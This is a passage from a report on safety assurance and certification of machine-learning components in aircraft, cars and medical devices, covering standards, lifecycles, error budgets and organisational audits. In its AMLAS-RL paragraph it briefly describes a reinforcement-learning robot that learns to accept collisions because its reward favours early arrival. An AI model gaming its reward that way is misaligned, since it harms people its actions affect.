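- **Class II:** Existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
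- **Class III:** Existing standards aren't enough, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

The scheme also grades how a product uses the technology. The car examples here are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | Network that diagnoses a failing camera |
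| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Tool that helps write the braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | Tool that helps write a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | Route planner that avoids crowded streets, so the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | Isolated, with no effect on the safety function | Voice assistant that plays music |

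The risk-reduction methods in existing standards are enough for Class I technology at any level and for any technology at level D. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs additional requirements, and ISO and IEC knew of no adequate approach for Class III technology when they published the report in January 2024. The scheme also limits levels A1 to C to systems that finish learning during development, so a detector that kept learning on the road would not qualify for those levels.

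The pedestrian detector is at level A1. Its libraries belong to Class I, but under TR 5469 deep-learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. Whether there is any known way to make the detector acceptable depends on which of those two classes it belongs to, and the scheme doesn't determine which class applies. Developers have to work out which properties their model needs and whether any known method can establish them. They can also redesign the car so that a conventional radar system provides all the emergency braking that safety requires, which would make the learned detector an extra precaution at level C.

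TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. BSI, Britain's standards body, reports that a joint group from the international committees on AI and functional safety is writing it. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Developers will use Part 1 alongside the functional-safety standards for their field, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

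## What does a safety lifecycle for machine learning contain?

A safety lifecycle for machine learning keeps the conventional V-model for the system as a whole and adds stages for the data, the training and the trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described one of the most detailed versions in a concept paper of March 2024. EASA calls the added stages learning assurance. They consist of planned activities that provide evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data, the training and the model. The paper sets out what EASA expects from companies, but it isn't legally binding.

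EASA draws the process as a W because developers in effect build the model twice. They train it on powerful computers and verify it, then convert it to run on the aircraft and verify the converted version. Conventional engineering comes before and after these steps, going from the requirements for the aircraft down to the learned component and back up to tests of the complete system.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analyses a system that could go through this process. As an airliner taxis, a forward-facing camera sends images to a neural network trained to recognise No Entry signs, and software warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. Pai works out how accurate the network must be. The details in the next few steps, such as the weather limits, are invented to show what each step involves.

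### Operating conditions and data requirements

The team starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component must work. For the sign detector, these might include visibility, the height of the sun, rain on the lens and blur from vibration. EASA expects the team to give a range for each condition and note any links between conditions. The component's ranges can be narrower than the aircraft's. If crews taxi in 200 metres of visibility but the detector needs 400, the team has to say so, and something else has to protect the aircraft when visibility is below 400 metres. Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning review the list. The reviewed list is the evidence from this step, and it should catch any condition that the aircraft will meet but nobody designed for.

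The team then writes requirements for the data. These specify each image's source and resolution, how people should label it, how to protect the files from corruption, and how much of the operating conditions the images must cover. For example, the team might require images taken with the type of camera fitted to the aircraft, at the same height. Without that requirement, the team could gather 100,000 sharp photographs taken by people standing on the grass, and train a network without any images of signs from the aircraft's angle. The written requirements are the evidence for this stage, and the team should be able to use them to catch data that looks good but doesn't suit the job.

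### Collecting and checking the data

Next the team collects, labels and cleans the images. It keeps a record that lets an assessor trace each image to its source and repeat every change made to it. This record helps to find errors introduced during these steps. EASA's examples of such errors include using different cameras in development and in service, relying on a single source, labelling images wrongly, and removing supposed outliers. An image of a sign half buried in snow can look like an outlier, but the detector needs to learn from such images.

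The team also has to show that the data cover the operating conditions. One method EASA describes is to divide each condition into bands and count the images in every combination. With five conditions and ten bands for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and many will be rare. EASA expects the team's later checks of the model's performance to cover every pair of conditions, which in this example means only 1,000 combinations. A detector could pass those checks and still fail when low sun, wet ground and a dirty lens occur together.

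Each kind of scene should also appear in the data about as often as it will in service. Standard statistical tests can check this for simple quantities such as time of day or image brightness. These tests are limited, because two sets of images can have the same brightness and show very different airports. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds.

Finally, the team splits the data into three sets. It trains the network on one, uses a validation set to choose between versions, and keeps a test set for the final check. For safety-related uses, the test set must have no data point in common with the other two, although EASA may relax this for less critical uses. The documented split is evidence that the final score isn't inflated. Video needs a stricter split, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture.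 A network that has trained on one will probably do well on the other. The team could avoid this by keeping all the footage from some airports for the test set.

### Training the model and testing the result

Before training, the team writes down the type of model, the measure of error that training will minimise, the starting values and the scores it will accept. Recording the acceptable scores in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results. During training, the team records how the error falls and how well each version does on the validation set.

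If the team wants to use the training software as part of its evidence, it must qualify the software, which means showing that it is trustworthy for this purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the preferred approach is instead to depend on the software as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. Bezzecchi and Fabre work for helicopter makers, and Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics.

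EASA also wants evidence that training gives stable results. The team could repeat the training with some images replaced, a few labels wrong, or different random starting weights. If the resulting networks perform very differently, the chosen network's good score may be luck.

The hardest objective in this step is to give a generalisation bound, a guarantee about how much worse the model will do on new data than on its training data. One well-known bound is

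gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern that type of model can fit. If d is one million, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point takes about 120 billion examples. EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks these guarantees are often too weak to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. Developers can instead get a bound from a large test set, which doesn't depend on how complicated the model is.

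The team then verifies the trained model on the test set. It checks each requirement, adds noise to the images, and tries fog, snow, scenes from outside the operating conditions and images designed to fool the network. The results are evidence that the network hasn't just memorised its training images and that small disturbances don't cause errors. If the team studies the failures and retrains the network to fix them, it may need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent of the training. So far, mathematical proofs can show that no small change to a particular image would alter the network's answer, but not that this holds for every image the camera might take.

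### Moving the model to the aircraft's computer

The aircraft's computer is smaller than the ones used for training, so the team has to convert the model. Some changes, such as removing parts that only training needs, shouldn't affect what the model does. If a change can affect it, such as deleting connections or storing the weights less precisely, EASA has the team return to the training stage and verify the altered model. The team records every change and shows that the properties it cares about still hold.

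It then reruns the test set on the aircraft version and explains any difference in the results. This should catch errors that testing on the original computer would miss, such as differences in how two mathematical libraries round numbers, or answers that arrive too late to be useful. SAE International and EUROCAE treat graphics processors as ordinary hardware, but EASA says they need their own guidance because their parts can interfere with each other in very complex ways and their timing can vary.

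The team then checks whether it identified the operating conditions correctly, whether the test set covers all of them and whether it tested every requirement. EASA calls this "verification of verification". This check is useful because the team will have repeated the earlier steps many times, and a test set that suited the first version of the operating conditions may not suit the last. The process ends with conventional tests of the complete system.

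Too few learned components have gone through the W-shaped lifecycle for anyone to know how well completing it predicts a low failure rate. Integrity levels have the same weakness.

### Turning a safety target into an error rate

The W requires the team to set a pass mark for the network, but EASA's paper doesn't explain how to derive one from a safety target for the aircraft. Pai proposes a method and applies it to the sign detector.

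The pilots remain the main safeguard, so an earlier safety analysis rated a faulty warning as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows one minor failure per thousand flight hours. The analysts divided this allowance among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, and gave missed signs a limit of 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so they halved this limit to set the target, a probability of at most 2 in 10,000 that the detector misses a sign while the aircraft taxis.

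The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the detector must work from up to 85 metres away, and the pilot needs three seconds to react. That leaves the detector just over a second, in which it examines 12 images. Ordinary software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the system misses a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and each miss is independent of the others, then

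P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the chance of a missed sign down to about 1 in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore meet the target, because the system doesn't rely on any single image.

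The permitted miss rate depends on the choice of six detections. Requiring seven would lower it to about 8 per cent, and requiring five would raise it to about 17 per cent, though presumably with more false alarms. Pai leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. He also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign, and that the mix of scenes stays the same over time.

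The most important assumption is independence, and Pai says it doesn't hold. The 12 images come from one camera moving towards one sign, so if dirt or glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case where the network gets all 12 right or all 12 wrong, a miss rate of 0.1 means the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Even a rare problem can make the system miss too many signs. Suppose low sun blinds the camera throughout one approach in a thousand, and the network otherwise misses 9 per cent of images. Its average miss rate would be about 9.1 per cent, which meets the requirement, but the system would miss at least one sign in a thousand, five times the target.

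Pai answers that engineers can use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them. They have to test the detector on realistic sequences in which the errors are related, and they also have to verify the overall target. The low-sun example shows why verifying the rate per image isn't enough. By the 3/r0 rule, the team would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a miss to have 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets the overall target. That would take a lot of taxiing, but it is possible because the failure is only a minor one.

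Pai also calculates that the team needs 26,393 test images for a 99.9 per cent chance that the measured rate per image is within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate. The images must also be independent, so the same number of consecutive video frames would be much weaker evidence. The figure is a worst case, and other statistical methods could reduce it.

### AMLAS and the standard for cars

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published another lifecycle, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages correspond fairly closely to EASA's steps.

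| AMLAS stage | What the developer must argue | Closest part of the W |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | The system's hazards determine what the learned component has to do | Requirements for the component |
| Safety requirements | The component's performance and robustness targets follow from those needs | Operating conditions and component requirements |
| Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Data requirements, collection and checks |
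| Model learning | The trained model meets its requirements on development data | Training and validation |
| Model verification | It also meets them on separate data | Verification of the trained model |
| Model deployment | It still meets them inside the real system | Implementation and final verification |

EASA and AMLAS differ mainly in what the developer hands over. EASA lists objectives and the evidence it expects for each. Under AMLAS, the developer writes part of a safety case at each stage, explaining why the evidence is good enough. For the sign detector, the developer would have to argue that a miss rate of 0.1 per image is safe, and a reviewer could challenge this by pointing out that the errors aren't independent. EASA goes into more detail about moving the model to the aircraft's computer, where differences in rounding and timing appear.

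AMLAS covers supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. In 2025, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program largely generates its own data as it practises, usually in a simulator, so there is no fixed set of labelled images to check. An assessor must check whether the simulator is realistic and the reward encourages safe behaviour. For example, a robot that loses ten points for a collision but gains a hundred for arriving early may learn to accept collisions. They demonstrated their version, AMLAS-RL, on a wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The demonstration shows how someone could write a safety argument for such a program, but it is a small test.

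In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars as a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires less consensus than a full standard. It connects ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI development. It covers safety requirements for the AI, data, design, verification and monitoring after release, and developers must support the result with a safety argument, as in AMLAS.

### Is the aviation standard finished?

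The SAE International and EUROCAE committee that wrote the statement of concerns about machine learning planned to publish its new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on use cases, once due in the second quarter of 2026, is now planned for June 2027.

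SAE's first ballot on the draft, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The first edition will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and the committee plans to add techniques such as reinforcement learning in a second edition.

Regulators have therefore had to proceed without a finished standard. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. It took comments until March 2026 and hadn't responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules, and systems that operate with no person present.

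Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA handles early applications case by case, using the concept paper as a guide. At first it will accept only learned components below the two most critical levels, A and B. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. The company chose it partly because a bad recommendation does little harm. It gave the FAA a description of the network, the training data and process, and the test results, and the two agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The agreement shows that a regulator can accept a learned component in a low-risk role, but it provides little evidence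 about whether one could accept a component on which lives depend.

### Monitors, backups and checks in service

If developers can't fully verify a model, they can limit the damage it does when it is wrong. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor written without machine learning checks the system as it runs and switches to a backup if danger approaches. For example, a learned autopilot might choose an aircraft's route, while a monitor switches to the backup if the aircraft is about to fly too close to the ground. The monitor needs only the aircraft's position and speed and the height of the terrain, so nobody has to understand why the autopilot chose that route.

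This works best when the danger is easy to measure. A monitor for the No Entry sign detector is harder to design, because a program that could tell whether the network had missed a sign would itself be a sign detector. The monitor could instead use other information, such as the aircraft's position on an airport map. This would work in fog, but the map might not show a taxiway that the airport closed that morning.

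The system also needs something safe to switch to. An aircraft can usually stop if it is on the ground, but in the air it has to keep flying. Having a backup doesn't let the developer do less work on the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA doesn't reduce the required rigour just because a learned component is part of a larger system.

A safety lifecycle also usually includes checking the model after it enters service. EASA wants the system to record data for continuing safety assessment, the developer's own performance monitoring, and accident investigations. Such data can reveal drift, which occurs when operating conditions gradually stop resembling the training data. For example, if an airport replaced its painted signs with illuminated ones, the miss rate there would rise even though nobody had changed the network.

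Pilots will notice if the detector warns them about a sign that doesn't exist, but if it misses a real sign and the pilot sees it anyway, nobody will know unless someone compares the recordings with a map of the airport's signs. Checks in service also find a problem only after the public has been exposed to it, as Strigini pointed out about self-driving cars, so they suit uses where early mistakes do little harm.

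### Approving retraining in advance

When monitoring shows that a model has become less accurate, the developer will want to retrain it. If every new version needs a full review, the developer may put off an update that would make the product safer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans, and the FDA issued final guidance for software that uses AI two years later. In the plan, which is submitted with the device, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

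For example, the plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new models of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 90 per cent of strokes in a fresh test set and does no worse than the old one on existing scanners. The manufacturer would need a new review to have the software find tumours as well, because that would change what the device is for.

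The safety of this arrangement depends mostly on the test in the plan, since the regulator won't look at each new version. If each unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the manufacturer tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, assuming independent results. Reusing the same test set is also a problem, because developers learn what is in it. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts and specifies the source of new test data.

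### What remains unsolved

Two research projects have looked for methods to fill the gaps in learning assurance. EASA managed the first, the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) (EASA, 2024). In this project, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years studying how to show that data are representative, that a model will work on new data, and that both the model and its training are robust. They tested methods on complex aviation examples and proposed a practical way to carry out the W-shaped process.

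The project produced no general test for whether a data set is complete. EASA concluded that developers must judge this case by case, using several tools and usually a lot of expert work. One tool reduces each data point to two or three numbers and plots them, so that an empty patch suggests missing data. But a plot with no empty patches doesn't prove that the data are complete, because reducing an image to three numbers throws away nearly everything in it. The underlying difficulty is that developers rarely have reliable information about how often each situation occurs in service, and without it they can't say how much a gap matters.

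The FAA sponsored the other project, which ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and reviewed run-time assurance, plans for dealing with failures, and ways of verifying learned components. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), found that people in aviation are still unsure how to use and certify these systems with confidence and need better methods for handling uncertainty in a model's output. It recommended more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI, as well as new standards and certification processes written specifically for AI.

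## What do assessors look for in the organisation?

Assessors examine the organisation as well as its records, because a team can keep good records without taking safety seriously. They look at how the organisation handles bad news and who has the power to stop a release. Assessors in the nuclear, aviation and car industries look for much the same practices, but the industries differ on how independent the assessor must be and whether outsiders can see the results.

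### How an assessment runs

An assessor visiting the company that makes the pedestrian detector starts with documents such as the organisation chart, the safety plan, the procedures and the report of the previous assessment. Some problems are already visible in these. For example, a procedure may require the safety manager's signature when the company hasn't had a safety manager since March.

The assessor then interviews people at several levels of the company. The assessor might ask everyone what would happen if the detector missed its accuracy target a week before launch. A director says a release board would delay the launch. The project manager says the board exists but has never delayed anything, and a data engineer has never heard of it. Each answer may be honest, and the assessor learns more from the differences between them than from the director's answer alone. Junior staff need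 to be interviewed without their manager in the room.

The assessor then checks what people said against a sample of records. The assessor should choose the sample, because a company that chooses its own ten records will choose ten good ones. If a share f of the records has some fault, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one in ten software changes skipped its safety review, a sample of 10 changes has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance. If only one in a thousand skipped its review, a sample of 29 has only about a 3 per cent chance of including one. Sampling is good at finding frequent lapses but not rare ones, so assessors also pick out records that look risky, such as a problem report closed the night before a launch.

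The assessor then reports any nonconformities, which ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides into major and minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works, as when a company reviews none of its software changes. A minor one is a more isolated lapse. The company has to find the cause of each, and it can't get its certificate until it has dealt with the major ones. The certificate lasts three years, and the assessor visits at least once a year before renewal to check whether the company made its corrections and whether they worked. For example, a new review form won't help if engineers skipped reviews because they had no time.

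### What ISO 26262 asks of managers

Part 2 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers management. Some of its requirements apply to the whole company, on subjects such as safety culture, competence and quality management. Others apply to each project, which needs a safety plan, a safety case and a formal release for production.

The company must create and maintain a safety culture, which the standard defines as lasting values and attitudes that lead people to put safety ahead of competing goals. Since nobody can inspect values directly, the standard also requires managers to provide enough people and time for safety work, give those responsible for safety the authority to do their jobs, and keep a process for learning from earlier projects.

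The organisation also has to make sure that people are competent for their roles. LHP, an engineering consultancy, recommends a matrix of the skills each role needs. It would include knowledge of the product and experience of launching one, because a functional safety expert who doesn't know the product can still leave gaps.

The rules on safety anomalies set out how to escalate problems. An anomaly is anything unexpected that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. Whoever finds one must be able to report it to the people responsible for safety. The company can close it only by fixing it or by giving a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the anomaly stays open and goes to more senior people.

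The standard requires several kinds of independent check. Confirmation reviews examine important documents such as the hazard analysis. A functional safety audit examines whether the team followed its processes. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the product achieves functional safety and recommends accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it.

### How independent is the assessor?

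ISO 26262 has four grades of independence for these checks.

| Grade | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The company should do the check and, if it does, must use someone other than the author |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct manager, must do it |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over the release must do it |

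For audits and assessments, the standard sets no requirement at ASIL A, then requires I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. Reviews of the hazard analysis require I3 at every ASIL, because a mistake in that analysis could assign a dangerous function too low an ASIL and weaken all the later checks.

Even I3 allows the assessor to be an employee of the company. In conformity assessment terms, an assessment by an employee is first-party, so it isn't certification in the strict sense.

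IEC 61508 has a similar scale. It requires at least an independent person at SIL 1 and an independent organisation at SIL 4. For the levels in between, the requirement depends on factors such as how new and complex the design is. A large company can sometimes use a separately managed unit of its own as the independent organisation. IEC 61508 also requires the company to name the people responsible for functional safety, manage their competence, and promptly follow up recommendations from hazard analyses, assessments and incident reports.

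*Communication channels in safety analysis* (2018), a case study of industrial companies, describes a common arrangement in which a functional safety department sits outside the development team, its manager monitors whether projects follow the standards, and an auditor or assessor checks the projects periodically. An in-house assessor knows the product well and can see it often, but has the same chief executive as the people who want to launch it. An outside assessor is free of that pressure but may want the company's business next year. Useful questions are therefore who can dismiss the assessor and what happened the last time one recommended rejecting a product.

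### Signs of a good or poor safety culture

An annex to Part 2 of ISO 26262 contrasts signs of poor and good safety culture. These are paraphrases of some of the main ones.

| Poor safety culture | Good safety culture |
|---|---|
| Nobody can trace who made a safety decision | Records show who is accountable for each decision |
| Cost and schedule always come before safety | Safety has the highest priority |
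| Rewards favour speed and savings | Rewards favour safety, and people who take dangerous short cuts face penalties |
| The people who do the work have undue influence over those who check it | The people who check the work are independent enough to object |
| The company relies on tests at the end of development | Engineers look for problems from the start |
| Managers fill review groups with people who agree and treat dissenters as troublemakers | Managers seek different views and encourage people to disclose problems |

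The annex is guidance, so a company doesn't automatically fail for showing a sign from the left-hand column. But many of the signs leave evidence. An assessor can read the bonus scheme to see whether the head of the detector team earns more by launching on time, and the minutes of review meetings to see whether anyone disagreed. If nobody did in 40 meetings, the engineers may have agreed each time, or they may have learned not to object.

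Some researchers have tried to turn such signs into a score, though a good score may not predict fewer accidents. In *A method for quantitative measurement of safety culture based on ISO 26262*, Khabbaz Saberi, Benders and colleagues (2018) wrote that safety culture was still relatively new in car research and development.

### Autonomous products and aviation

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, makes safety culture part of the safety case. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), one of the standard's clauses covers how safety culture helps to reduce risk and strongly recommends that developers use metrics to evaluate their culture. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the product is in use. Developers can't rely only on lagging indicators,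 which count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. They also need leading indicators, which give earlier warning, for instance by counting how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly.

A leading indicator of safety culture might be how long staff wait for an answer to a safety report. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because it can fall when there are fewer problems or when people are afraid to mention them.

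Aviation requires many organisations to run a safety management system, a set of formal arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking the controls and learning from events. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, divides it into four parts:

- Safety policy covers management's commitment, its objectives and who is accountable for safety.
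- Safety risk management covers finding hazards, judging the risks and choosing controls.
- Safety assurance covers measuring whether the controls work and managing changes.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

For example, an airline's pilots might report that a taxiway sign is hard to see at dusk. Under risk management, the airline tells crews to taxi more slowly there. Under assurance, it checks a few months later whether crews are doing so and whether they still miss the sign, because issuing the instruction doesn't show that it worked.

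American airlines have had to run safety management systems since 2018. In 2024, the FAA extended the requirement to some companies that design and build aircraft, whose position is closer to an AI developer's. An airline can observe its own flights every day, while a manufacturer has to get much of its information about problems in service from its customers.

### Nuclear power's visiting teams and private ratings

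In 1982, the IAEA began sending teams of experts, called Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs), to nuclear power stations at the invitation of the host country. A typical mission lasts about three weeks. The experts, many of whom run plants in other countries, read documents, interview staff and watch them work. They cover subjects from leadership and training to maintenance and emergency planning. They make recommendations and suggestions, and record good practices that other plants could copy. About 18 months later, a smaller team returns to judge whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress on it or made too little progress. The IAEA normally publishes the report unless the host country objects.

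Assessors can learn things by watching people work that they would miss in interviews. An operator may sincerely say that everyone follows the written procedure, while the assessor sees the procedure lying closed on a desk.

A host country can also ask for an independent assessment of safety culture, and plants can assess their own. IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) describes how to do a self-assessment using document reviews, questionnaires, observation, focus groups and interviews. The assessors describe the culture they find before comparing it with the IAEA's view of a strong one, which makes them less likely to overlook anything that view leaves out.

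American nuclear companies founded their own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and they fund it. INPO sends teams to evaluate plants and gives each site a rating, where 1 is the best. In 2012, it published ten traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns.

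INPO doesn't publish the ratings, and when it shares lessons with the rest of the industry, it usually leaves out the plant's name. The argument for secrecy is that staff will be more open with other operators if their words won't appear in a newspaper. The ratings still have consequences, because the chief executives of other companies learn of poor performers and the industry's mutual insurer considers ratings when setting premiums. Every company also has an interest in how the others perform, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

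But because of INPO's secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether it is too lenient or whether plants with good ratings go on to have fewer serious events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects these plants, and it publishes its findings. An AI industry that copied INPO without a public regulator would have only the private assessments.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue for machine learning

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz produced one of the first audit catalogues for machine learning. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) limits the first version to supervised learning in uses where errors do little harm. The much longer *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) divides the current catalogue into secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy.

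The functional requirements have 13 sections that follow the development of the system from its purpose to its documentation. Their core is a statistical test. The developer must define where the system will operate, set minimum requirements based on the risks, and test the system on independent samples from that setting. For example, the system may have to make the right decision in at least 99 per cent of cases. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 300 samples without an error, according to the rule of three.

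Auditors also consider the competence of the development team. Schweighofer and colleagues list the mistakes they typically find in audits. Some are purely technical, such as putting frames from the same video into both the training and test data. Others are more about the team's behaviour. Some teams study the cases that confirm their expectations and overlook the ones where the model does badly. Others find a systematic weakness when they analyse difficult cases, but ignore it because the overall score looks good enough. INSAG would have called that a lack of a questioning attitude. The list doesn't include how often each mistake occurs.

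The developers of the catalogue see its test of the finished model as its main advantage. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) describes the certificate as the first on the market to cover the quality of the final product as well as the development process. An outside review of such catalogues, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues in the Light of the AI Act* (2025), found that the 2021 version focused mainly on technical matters and cybersecurity. None of the newer version's 13 functional sections covers managers' incentives or protection for people who report errors, so a team with a poor safety culture could pass those sections.

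The certificate also has limited legal weight. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that it isn't part of an accredited scheme or the official assessment under the EU's AI Act. It certifies that a system meets the requirements in TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 of the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI that any organisation can use. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, including a process for reporting concerns. The organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

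An accredited body can certify an organisation to ISO/IEC 42001. As with ISO 9001, the certificate covers the management system, not the product. Schweighofer and colleagues write that the accredited schemes available in 2025 focus on management or single aspects of performance and don't establish whether a system is technically trustworthy. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, though outside audits of frontier developers involve much more than this standard.

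Article 17 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. They must write down their procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and set out what managers and other staff are responsible for. Smaller companies can apply these requirements in a way that suits their size. The article doesn't mention safety culture.

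These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own quality management system, and no outside assessor has to visit. Article 17 doesn't apply directly to the pedestrian detector or to AI in aircraft, because the Act leaves cars and civil aviation mainly to their own safety laws.

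### Audited safety management for self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars will face a stricter check of their organisation. In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the full life of the driving system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires a safety management system for EU approval of fully automated vehicles.

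The new regulation isn't in force yet. The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Members of the 1958 treaty accept each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gave them six months to object, and the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States, Canada and China approved the rules under a 1998 treaty. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that this treaty has no mutual recognition. Those countries have to write the rules into their own law before they can enforce them, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

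In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the draft rules relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. That reliance makes the quality of the audit very important. Under the draft guidance, authorities would check that the company's safety policy includes evidence of commitment to safety and describes how the company engages staff in a culture of safety.

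Some of the proposed edits would weaken that guidance. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would replace the original expectation of "effective" channels of communication with a check only that channels exist. The stated reason is to streamline the text, but a company could satisfy the new wording with a reporting hotline that everyone is afraid to call. Another edit would no longer expect companies to actively develop competence through structured training, and would instead check that they have training plans.

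The guidance could still change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules discussion for November and possible adoption for March 2027, after the regulation is due to take effect. On 2 October, the European Commission also proposed amendments for a second phase of the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these amendments would harmonise how authorities audit safety management systems and require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

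### Ten practices and what counts as evidence

Assessors in most of these schemes look for similar practices. The table lists ten, with examples of evidence that would persuade an assessor and what each practice could mean for a machine-learning team.

| Practice | Evidence an assessor would accept | Equivalent in a machine-learning team |
|---|---|---|
| Putting safety before schedule | Minutes of a launch that managers delayed for safety reasons | The team holds back a model that fails on one type of scene |
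| Clear responsibility | A named person signed each safety decision and had the authority to refuse | Every data set, model and release has an owner |
| Competence | Skills matrix, training records and samples of work | Engineers can explain data leakage, and labellers pass a test on difficult images |
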